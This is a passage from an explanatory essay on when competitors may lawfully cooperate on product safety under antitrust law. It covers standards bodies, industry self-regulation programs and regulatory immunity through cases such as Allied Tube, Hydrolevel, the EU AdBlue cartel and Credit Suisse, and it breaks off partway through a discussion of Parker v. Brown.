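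The complaint also alleged that the companies tried to delay exhaust controls. According to the government, they agreed in early 1964 to tell California that they could not install the controls before the 1967 model year. That June, the state approved four devices made by outside manufacturers, which made exhaust controls mandatory for the 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the earlier deadline with their own equipment.

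The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the case never went to trial. The decree barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, restricted their exchanges of technical information and required them to license the shared patents to others without royalties.

If the allegations were true, the shared patents helped weaken each carmaker's incentive to invent better devices. A carmaker that invents one normally hopes to sell more cars or charge its rivals for using it. Under the 1955 agreement it could not charge them, and with a common installation date it could not install the device before they did. The 1984 Act would now protect much of the joint research, subject to the rule of reason, but not an agreement on when to install the equipment.

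A and B could object that the comparison is unfair, because they want to remove a dangerous product and the carmakers allegedly delayed a safer one. That difference matters greatly to the public, but it is harder for outsiders to see, because the carmakers also had engineers, meetings and a technical explanation for waiting. California could challenge that explanation only because companies outside the agreement had built devices that worked. If every capable company had joined, the state would have had much less evidence.

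### The European carmakers and diesel exhaust

In July 2021, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, reached a formal finding in a similar case involving Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche). Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can generally clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

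The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that the others would not try to win customers by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, and this agreement not to compete was their offence. The Commission did not find that they had conspired to cheat on emissions tests, which was the subject of the separate Volkswagen scandal.

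All three companies admitted their part and settled. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel for restricting technical development without also fixing prices or dividing markets.

The Commission objected to only some of the engineers' joint work. It told the companies they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose.

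## When may a standards body shut a product out as unsafe?

The Commission allowed an agreement among rival European carmakers to use a common filler neck. American courts are also fairly tolerant of technical standards, although a standard can remove a product from the market as effectively as a direct agreement between two competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain kinds of product. Companies usually reach such agreements inside a standards body, an organisation in which firms and others write technical or safety requirements for products.

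Most of these standards are voluntary, and they cover many ordinary household products. Millions of Americans cook on gas stoves, for example, and GAO's *Safety of Gas Stoves*, a report from the congressional audit office, describes how voluntary standards for them develop through a consensus process. But a manufacturer may find a voluntary standard very hard to ignore. The National Electrical Code, which was at issue in *Allied Tube*, comes from the National Fire Protection Association, a private group that then had more than 31,500 members. A product outside the Code met several obstacles:

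- Many state and local governments copied the Code into law with little or no change.
- Testing laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories (UL) would not normally put their label on the product.
- Many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not follow the Code.
- Many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use the product.

A factory could lawfully make the product and still have almost no buyers. If a similar code for paint stripper capped the amount of solvent in a can, A and B would not need to promise each other anything about the cheap product, because shops and insurers would drive it off the market.

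### The burner that could not get gas

Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested such products and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice, but the Association did not approve it. The company sued the Association and ten of its members, six of which made burners. It alleged that competitors influenced the tests, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed.

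Two of the other defendants were local gas utilities that, according to the complaint, refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the case because the company had not shown that the public was buying noticeably fewer burners or had lost a superior product.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). It held that the alleged refusal to supply gas for the company's burners was the kind of restraint the law forbids by its nature, even though the victim was one small manufacturer. Nobody will buy a gas burner they can't get gas for. The ruling let the company continue its suit but did not establish that the tests were rigged.

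The utilities' refusal to supply gas made the case much easier to decide than a dispute over a seal alone. When an association withholds its seal, customers can reject its opinion, but they have no choice once the utilities cut off the gas. In a footnote to *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court later noted that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be. So an association that includes A and B could probably decline to certify C's cheap stripper if it had good technical reasons. If its members also stopped the supplier from selling C any solvent, they would again be boycotting C.

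### The letter about boilers

A standards body can also do serious damage without any boycott. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the time of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

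McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a different design, which briefly delayed the fuel cutoff so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as they did with all such inquiries, and he wrote the reply.

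He could do this alone because he called the reply "unofficial". An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the Society's stationery. It warned that with a time delay there could be no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The warning was made in bad faith, and it was also bad engineering, because a device placed high enough in the boiler can wait a moment and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

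Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME wrote back that the code did not prohibit time delays. The letter ended with a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. When a newspaper reported the affair two years later, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and commended him for being forthright. His role came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

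The other defendants settled, which left ASME. It argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable by six votes to three, because James and Hardin had acted with ASME's apparent authority and customers had trusted its name. The majority reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for what it approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. The Court also criticised ASME for leaving the interpretation to Hardin "without any meaningful safeguards". ASME changed its procedures in response to the suit.

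In 1973 an executive at James's employer recommended keeping him on because he was skilled at getting code-writing bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive credited this strategy for a market share of more than 70 percent.

### The packed meeting

The steel companies in *Allied Tube* had a better safety argument than James did. They made steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit was steel, and the National Electrical Code allowed it. In 1980 Indian Head began to offer plastic conduit, which it described as easier to bend, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But there was some scientific reason to fear that the plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

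Indian Head asked the National Fire Protection Association to add plastic conduit to the 1981 Code. One of the Association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with others in the industry to plan how to stop it. According to *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the appeals court's opinion in the same case, Allied pledged to bring at least 100 people to vote against the proposal.

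The steel companies recruited 230 new members and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and attendance. Allied Tube alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director and employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain what was wrong with plastic. The proposal lost 394 to 390. Indian Head appealed to the Association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around its rules but had not broken them.

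Indian Head sued, and the jury applied the rule of reason. It found that Allied had broken none of the Association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable, because packing the meeting had harmed competition and Allied could have opposed plastic conduit in a less restrictive way. The jury set Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which the law would triple to $11.4 million. The Association later accepted plastic conduit, in 1984 for buildings of less than three storeys and in 1987 for all buildings.

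### Why lobbying law did not save the steel makers

In the Supreme Court, Allied's main defence was that it had been lobbying. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, antitrust law does not punish rivals for jointly asking the government to restrain trade. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court protected the campaign even though the railroads intended to harm the truckers and had used deceptive methods. In 1965, the *Pennington* case extended the protection to efforts to influence executive officials. The doctrine does not protect a sham, in which the firms do not genuinely want the government to act.

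The doctrine lets A and B jointly ask the state legislature to ban the cheap stripper. If it does, they are not liable for having asked, even if they mainly wanted to sell more of the expensive one. Until the ban passes, though, each must decide separately whether to keep selling the cheap one.

Allied argued that it had been doing much the same thing, because so many governments copied the Code that the best way to influence the law was to influence the Code. The Supreme Court conceded that this argument had "some force". Governments did adopt the 1981 Code, and this caused most of the damage to plastic conduit. But the jury had compensated Indian Head only for the harm that exclusion from the Code caused by itself, in places where builders could still lawfully use plastic conduit.

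Seven of the nine justices refused immunity for that private harm. No government had given the Association any official authority, and many of the people voting had money at stake. Allied had also supplied the votes that made the decision, rather than just trying to persuade an independent body. The majority worried that Allied's argument would let rivals fix a price and escape liability by proposing the same price to a regulator. Bribery, too, is unlawful even though it might be the most effective way to influence officials.

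The majority admitted that the case was close to the line. Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, objected that people who help write safety codes for governments to adopt would now face antitrust suits whenever their efforts harmed competition and failed the rule of reason. The majority replied that its ruling covered only people with an economic interest who exercise decision-making power in a body made up of market participants. Steel companies could still lobby governments directly, and they could present accurate scientific evidence to the Association and argue for it vigorously.

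### What a lawful standard looks like

Two appeals courts ruled for standards bodies in the same year. In one case, Consolidated Metal Products sued the American Petroleum Institute for failing to certify its new kind of sucker rod, the long steel rod that drives the pump at the bottom of an oil well. The Fifth Circuit held that a trade association does not break the law merely by evaluating a product unfavourably, so long as it does not constrain anyone to follow its advice. Oil companies could still buy an uncertified rod if they thought it was good.

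Clamp-All, which made couplings for joining cast-iron pipes, sued after a group of pipe makers wrote a specification based on a different coupling. Stephen Breyer, then a First Circuit judge and later a Supreme Court justice, reasoned that a shared specification can cost less than separate ones, give buyers useful information and help assure quality. Clamp-All could not show harm to competition that outweighed these benefits.

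No court has turned these decisions into a checklist, and in *Allied Tube* the Supreme Court expressly declined to set out the rules of liability for private standards. Still, the cases give a fair idea of how A and B should proceed if they want a safety standard for paint stripper. They should open membership to C, decorators, toxicologists, insurers and fire officials. No group of sellers should be able to outvote everyone else. Someone with no stake in the outcome should check interpretations of the standard before the body issues them.

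The standard also needs technical grounds that an outsider can examine. A limit on how fast vapour builds up in a closed room is easier to defend than a ban on the solvent by name, because C can redesign its product to meet the limit. If C fails the test, it should get written reasons and a right to appeal to people who do not work for A or B. A formal appeal may not be enough, because Indian Head had one but the board considered only whether anyone had broken the rules.

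The last safeguard, and the one that matters most in court, is that C must remain free to sell without approval, and buyers free to buy. A purely advisory standard will therefore leave some cheap cans on the shelves, which is awkward for anyone trying to get a deadly product off the market. To remove those cans, A and B can lawfully persuade a government to make the standard compulsory, but they cannot lawfully agree to cut off C.

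### What Congress gave standards bodies in 2004

After *Hydrolevel*, a nonprofit society could owe treble damages for what a volunteer did in its name. Congress reduced that risk with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which added standards bodies to the joint research statute. A qualifying body's standards work now gets much the same protection as a research venture. Courts judge it under the rule of reason, and the body does not owe treble damages if it notified the agencies in time.

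To qualify for the statute's protection, a standards body must develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Congress thus required much the same safeguards that had been missing in the earlier cases. The protection covers interpreting a standard and using it to certify products, but not fixing prices or dividing markets.

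The companies that take part get none of this protection. The Act excludes them from the definition of a standards body, and a separate provision leaves their antitrust treatment unchanged. If A and B used a stripper standard to force their customers onto the expensive product, the body that published the standard might owe the $40 million overpayment plus costs and fees, while A and B could still owe three times the overpayment.

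The distinction makes sense because McDonnell & Miller gained when Hydrolevel lost customers, and ASME did not. A company that sits on a committee judging its rivals' products is constantly tempted to misuse its position, and treble damages help restrain it. But they may also keep honest companies off the committee, which then loses some of the people who know most about the danger.

Even ASME might have struggled to use the Act if it had been in force in 1971. ASME could have argued that Hardin was interpreting a standard, but Hydrolevel could have answered that one man's letter replying to his own question did not come from an open or balanced procedure.

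### The saw that stops

In the cases so far, companies used a standard to keep a product out. Table saw makers were instead accused of working together to avoid having to make their products safer.

Around 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a saw that detects skin. The blade carries a small electrical signal. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, so the user usually gets a nick instead of an amputation. Gass's company, SawStop, offered to license the technology to the major toolmakers. None of them put it on the market, and SawStop began making saws itself.

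In 2014 SawStop sued the toolmakers, alleging that they had agreed at a trade association meeting in October 2001 to turn down its brake technology together. They allegedly feared lawsuits, because if one large company sold a saw with the brake, people who lost fingers on the other companies' saws could ask why those had none. SawStop also accused the toolmakers of using their influence at UL, which writes a safety standard for table saws, to keep UL from requiring the technology.

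A trial judge dismissed the whole case. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived the boycott claim by two votes to one. The majority thought the complaint met the test from *Twombly* because it named the meeting and the participants, described the plan and explained why each company would want the others to join. The dissenting judge thought it showed only that the companies had made similar decisions for their own reasons.

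All three judges upheld the dismissal of the main claims about the UL standard. The standard did not require SawStop's brake, but SawStop could still sell saws with one. Indian Head had lost sales because the Code left out its conduit, whereas SawStop had lost only the chance to have a standard force its competitors to buy a licence, which antitrust law does not entitle an inventor to.

In 2018 the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling that SawStop had filed its boycott claim too late, so no court decided whether the toolmakers had agreed to a boycott.

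Meanwhile, Gass and others had petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2003 for a mandatory rule. The law generally requires the Commission to rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it, so an industry's own standard can prevent a stricter federal rule. The UL standard relied on better blade guards, which many users remove. The Commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The revised proposal limited the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second.

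The toolmakers' trade association opposed the rule, which *Noerr-Pennington* allowed it to do. Its members had a reasonable competition argument, because SawStop held many patents on the technology and had used them to block imports of a Bosch saw that protected fingers in a different way. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up one key patent if the rule took effect. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so American toolmakers can still sell table saws without the technology.

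## How far may an industry police its own dangerous practices?

Some industries have gone beyond setting standards for their products and written rules for how their members behave, such as how they run a plant or which customers they turn away. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Companies in such an industry share a reputation, so one careless member can bring public anger and new regulation on all of them.

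Suppose A and B agree to sell the cheap paint stripper only to trained decorators instead of withdrawing it. The rule will reduce their sales, so each will suspect the other of cheating. They will want an inspector and a penalty, but the dressmakers' guild also had inspectors and fines, and it lost in the Supreme Court.

Five American or international programs have handled this problem differently.

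| Program | What members gave up | Who checked | What a defector faced | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters' advertising code | Some commercial time and some kinds of advertisement | The trade association | A hearing, suspension and loss of a seal | None, and the government sued |
| Nuclear operators' inspections | Freedom to run a plant below the industry's own standard | A joint institute | Pressure from other operators, or a report to the federal regulator | No exemption |
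| Chemical makers' Responsible Care | Freedom to ignore more than 100 management practices | Each company, at first | Offers of help | No exemption |
| Carmakers' braking pledge | Sales of cars without automatic braking | A federal agency and outside safety groups | Publication of its figures | A federal agency's support, but no exemption |
| DNA makers' screening | Suspicious orders | Each company | Little, since it could sell outside the program | Voluntary federal guidance, but no exemption |

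Only the broadcasters' code is known to have produced an antitrust ruling. The other four appear never to have been tested in court, but that does not make them lawful. The people a program harms may not know about it or may not be able to afford a lawsuit, and an agency that likes a program's aims may choose not to challenge it. Neither the lack of a lawsuit nor an agency's inaction would bind a judge who later heard a case.

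### The code that went to court

The National Association of Broadcasters, an American trade association, had sponsored a Television Code since 1952. By 1978 more than 65 percent of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for about 85 percent of viewing. The Code limited network affiliates to nine and a half minutes of commercials per hour of prime time, plus a little for promotions. It also limited how often they could interrupt a programme, and it banned advertising two products in a commercial shorter than a minute.

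The Association defended its limits on commercials as a protection for the public, much as the engineers had defended their ban on bidding, although too many commercials are not a danger like solvent vapour. The Justice Department sued in 1979, and in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held the two-product rule illegal per se. The rule required a company that wanted to mention two products to buy 60 seconds when 30 might have been enough. On a popular programme, the extra time could cost well over $100,000. A larger company could afford the full minute, but a small one could not use part of its only commercial to launch a second product.

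Judge Harold Greene was more lenient toward the limits on commercial time, although they looked like an ordinary output restriction. Commercial time might have been scarce even without the Code, because an hour has only sixty minutes and federal law already required stations to serve the public interest, which limited how much advertising they could carry. He ordered a trial under the rule of reason, at which the limits would fail if they had more than a trivial effect on prices. A heavily regulated industry may escape the per se rule for some restrictions even when it has no immunity.

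The Association also argued that the Code was voluntary, but it monitored subscribers and could suspend them, and one of its officials had said that the power to threaten expulsion "has its own inhibiting value". Judge Greene also doubted that an agreement without formal penalties would be any safer, because companies can pressure one another to comply by subtler means. He rejected the public-interest defence under *Professional Engineers* and wrote that it would not matter if the Association was right about the public interest. The Association's own manual had hurt its case by saying that self-regulation "directly backstops sales departments' revenue producing".

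The Association also pointed out that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, had praised the limits for children's programmes as comparable to rules it would otherwise have considered adopting. Judge Greene held that only Congress could grant immunity, but he left open whether the FCC's comments could help the Association at trial.

Nobody found out, because the Association settled. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the agreed judgment in November 1982, before hearing any testimony. The Association then abandoned the whole Code, including standards for programme content that the government had not challenged. (Congress passed a statute in 1990 to let the industry write joint guidelines on television violence.)

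### The nuclear inspectors

Reactor operators had a stronger reason than broadcasters to watch one another. After the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel that President Carter had set up (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The operators fund INPO themselves. According to the nuclear-power advocate Devanney, they acted because federal law makes them share the cost of a large accident at any American plant. He adds that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, which would make membership compulsory in practice.

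INPO's inspections are demanding. Each takes five to six weeks, according to a federal commission quoted by the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2011). Inspectors spend two weeks preparing and studying data from the plant, spend two weeks on site, and then review their findings.

An industry body can find a problem without getting it fixed, however. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO reported "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding, according to *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the local campaign group TMIA. In 1985 a federal inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

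The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a reactor, but it can report a dangerous plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the power to close it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut. This arrangement also reduces the antitrust risk because it leaves the decision to the government. If competing operators agreed to punish a plant by cutting off its fuel, they would be organising a boycott.

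In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His conclusion is plausible but hard to test, because INPO inspected every American nuclear plant, which left no uninspected plants for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island.

Most industries would struggle to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox point out that it had few members, that regulation limited competition among them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. An operator that sold power to captive local customers had little to gain from a rival's bad inspection. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that such a body would have to supplement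 strong federal regulation.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry started with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care program and made participation a condition of membership.

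The program's six codes covered plant safety, pollution, transport and relations with neighbours. They required certain practices but not specific results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target, and it could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the Association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the Association had expelled nobody for falling short.

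King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless became cleaner. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with the level they estimated for its size and line of business. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

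Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with its own record over time, but that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it.

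The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. It improved faster after 1990, and non-members accounted for the acceleration. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to companies that had not joined, in which case it helped, though not in the way the Association intended. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study did not measure accidents or worker injuries, which the codes were also supposed to reduce.

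They favor the explanation that some companies joined for the good name and then did little to earn it. Outsiders could not easily tell these companies from the serious ones, since all displayed the same membership. The researchers concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit penalties, imposed by informed outsiders. But they noted that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties a trade association can use. The industry therefore had a legal reason to be lenient as well as a selfish one.

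The industry later made the program stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program that outsiders verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside verification also makes sense for antitrust reasons, because an auditor who does not sell chemicals has no competitive reason to fail a plant and need not pass one company's production secrets to another.

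### The braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars in the United States. The system detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

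Unlike the chemical codes, the pledge set a target that outsiders could measure. At least 95 percent of each company's cars and light trucks had to have the system by the production year ending in August 2023. The performance standard was modest. According to an NHTSA fact sheet (2016), the system had to slow the car by at least 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both.

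A company that fell behind paid no fine, but its numbers were public. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that ten companies had already reached the target and that five were still fitting automatic emergency braking to fewer than half their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 companies, by their own figures, met the deadline. General Motors went from 73 percent to 98 percent in the final year, and Porsche from 70 percent to 96 percent.

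Automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes. The most detailed evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data through an independent operator. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1 percent less often than cars without it, and such crashes that caused a moderate or worse injury were 55.3 percent less frequent. Newer versions of the system did better than older ones. The data showed whether a car was built with the system, but not whether the driver had switched it off.

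It is harder to say how much of this benefit came from the pledge. When the pledge was announced, NHTSA estimated that it would make the brakes standard three years sooner than regulation could, and IIHS predicted that this would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries during those years. IIHS later raised its forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. Both IIHS figures are forecasts rather than observed results. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo had reached the target by 2019 and might have done so without any pledge. The late surge at General Motors and Porsche is better evidence that the deadline mattered, although by then carmakers could also expect a federal rule.

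Almost the whole industry had promised to make automatic braking standard, so buyers gradually lost the choice of a cheaper car without it. A plaintiff could have called that an agreement to restrict what carmakers sold. The carmakers would have had a good defense, because each had made its own written commitment, and the pledge set only a minimum standard and a deadline, so any of them could install better brakes sooner and advertise them. In the Los Angeles smog case, by contrast, the government alleged that carmakers had agreed not to install pollution controls before a common date. NHTSA's involvement would have helped to show that the carmakers' purpose was honest, but under Judge Greene's reasoning it could not give them immunity.

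The companies were less willing to accept a demanding standard. In 2023 NHTSA proposed to require brakes that could avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 miles per hour. It adopted a final rule in 2024, and the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then asked a federal appeals court to review it. The rule was to take full effect in September 2029, but in March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing a proposal to allow two more years, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The pledge quickly put a modest version of the technology on the road, and that was probably the most that all 20 competitors would have agreed to.

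### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a danger closer to catastrophe, because a customer might use their products to build a deadly virus. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members agreed to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who was buying. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010.

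Screening costs money and loses some sales, and a customer refused by one company can try another. A supplier can also follow its usual screening procedure and still miss a dangerous order. In an experiment reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple techniques to disguise the DNA, and 36 suppliers sent it.

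A study led by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in 2025, tested the screening software. They used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, and found that the software missed many of them. After suppliers improved the software, it caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been harmful. But they found and helped fix a weakness in several companies' screening without anyone agreeing to limit sales.

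The legal risk depends on how closely the companies coordinate their refusals. If they share a database and each decides for itself whether to fill an order, they look much like A and B paying for one set of vapour tests. If they circulate a list of customers whom none of them will serve, a customer on the list can call it a group boycott. The list would do more than the database to stop a dangerous buyer from shopping around, but it would also do more damage to an innocent scientist listed by mistake.

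### When a federal agency stands behind the rules

Stock exchanges, which operate under a federal statute, have faced the problem of mistaken exclusion. In the 1950s Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that depended on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. The Exchange temporarily approved the lines in 1958. In February 1959 it ordered its members to disconnect them and gave Silver no warning. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, and officials told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. One of his firms soon stopped operating.

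In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the Exchange's order to its members to cut their private wire connections with certain nonmember dealers would ordinarily be a group boycott and illegal per se. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC before he became a justice, had described the government's role as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The Exchange argued that its duty to regulate exempted it from antitrust law.

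The Court agreed only in part. Congress had not written an antitrust exemption into the 1934 Act, so the justices would infer one only where the Act could not work without it, and "only to the minimum extent necessary". The SEC could ask for changes to the Exchange's rules but could not review how the Exchange applied them to a particular firm. If antitrust courts stayed out, nobody would check whether the Exchange was protecting investors or hurting a competitor. The Exchange might have had good reasons for cutting Silver off, but it lost because it refused to tell him what they were or let him answer.

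Where the SEC did have power over the conduct, the Court was more willing to set aside antitrust law. In 1975 it rejected an antitrust suit over stockbrokers' fixed commissions because the SEC had authority over the rates and had been actively reviewing them for 15 years. The SEC was by then ending many fixed rates, but the Court noted that the agency could allow them again.

The Court drew these decisions together in *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors had sued ten leading investment banks that sold newly issued shares in several hundred technology companies during the dot-com boom. They alleged that the banks had agreed to give buyers popular shares only if the buyers also paid inflated commissions, took less attractive shares or promised to buy more later at rising prices. The Court asked whether securities law and the antitrust suit were "clearly incompatible",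 and looked at four factors:

- whether securities law gave a regulator authority to supervise the conduct
- whether the regulator actually used that authority
- whether applying both sets of laws risked giving companies conflicting instructions
- whether the conduct lay at the centre of what securities law regulates

Three of these factors were easily met. The SEC had broad power over share offerings and used it constantly, and banks must cooperate to sell a large new share issue. The third factor, whether securities and antitrust law would conflict, was harder because the investors said the SEC had already forbidden what the banks did, so both laws prohibited it. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the SEC had forbidden the conduct, but still ruled for the banks.

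Justice Breyer explained that the line between lawful and unlawful conduct was very fine. A bank could ask an investor how long they planned to hold a share, but not whether they would buy more immediately after the sale, and the same conversation might be interpreted either way. He expected juries around the country to reach different answers, and banks to avoid useful, lawful cooperation for fear of treble damages. He also saw less need for antitrust suits, since the SEC enforced its own rules and had to take competition into account, and injured investors could still sue under securities law.

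*Credit Suisse* does not protect every industry that has a federal regulator. The Court said that whether regulation implies immunity from the antitrust laws can vary from statute to statute, and that Congress sometimes settles the question in the text. Congress has done so for two of the industries above. The Atomic Energy Act says that it relieves nobody from the antitrust laws, and the statute under which NHTSA sets car-safety standards says that it does not exempt conduct those laws forbid. INPO and the carmakers would therefore have great difficulty claiming implied immunity, however closely they worked with their regulators.

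A and B would have trouble satisfying the first factor. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can restrict a dangerous paint stripper, but that does not give it authority over an agreement between the companies that make it. A and B would need an agency with authority to approve, change or forbid the agreement itself, and evidence that the agency was using that authority. Their customers would also be worse off than the investors in *Credit Suisse*, who could still turn to securities law after losing their antitrust claim. Product-safety law offers little to a decorator whose only complaint is that A and B made paint stripper more expensive.

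## When does a state government's backing protect a private agreement?

A state government can sometimes give competitors protection that a sympathetic federal agency cannot. Under the state-action doctrine, federal antitrust law does not apply to a restraint that a US state has clearly chosen and, where private parties carry it out, actively supervises. The doctrine comes from a case about a California program that limited raisin growers to selling less than a third of their crop on the open market.

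### The raisin program

In 1940 one region of California grew almost all the raisins that Americans ate and nearly half the world's crop. State law allowed growers there to ask for a marketing program that would restrict competition among them and keep prices up. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court described how the program divided the 1940 crop:

- Growers could sell 30 percent through ordinary channels, after paying a fee of $2.50 a ton.
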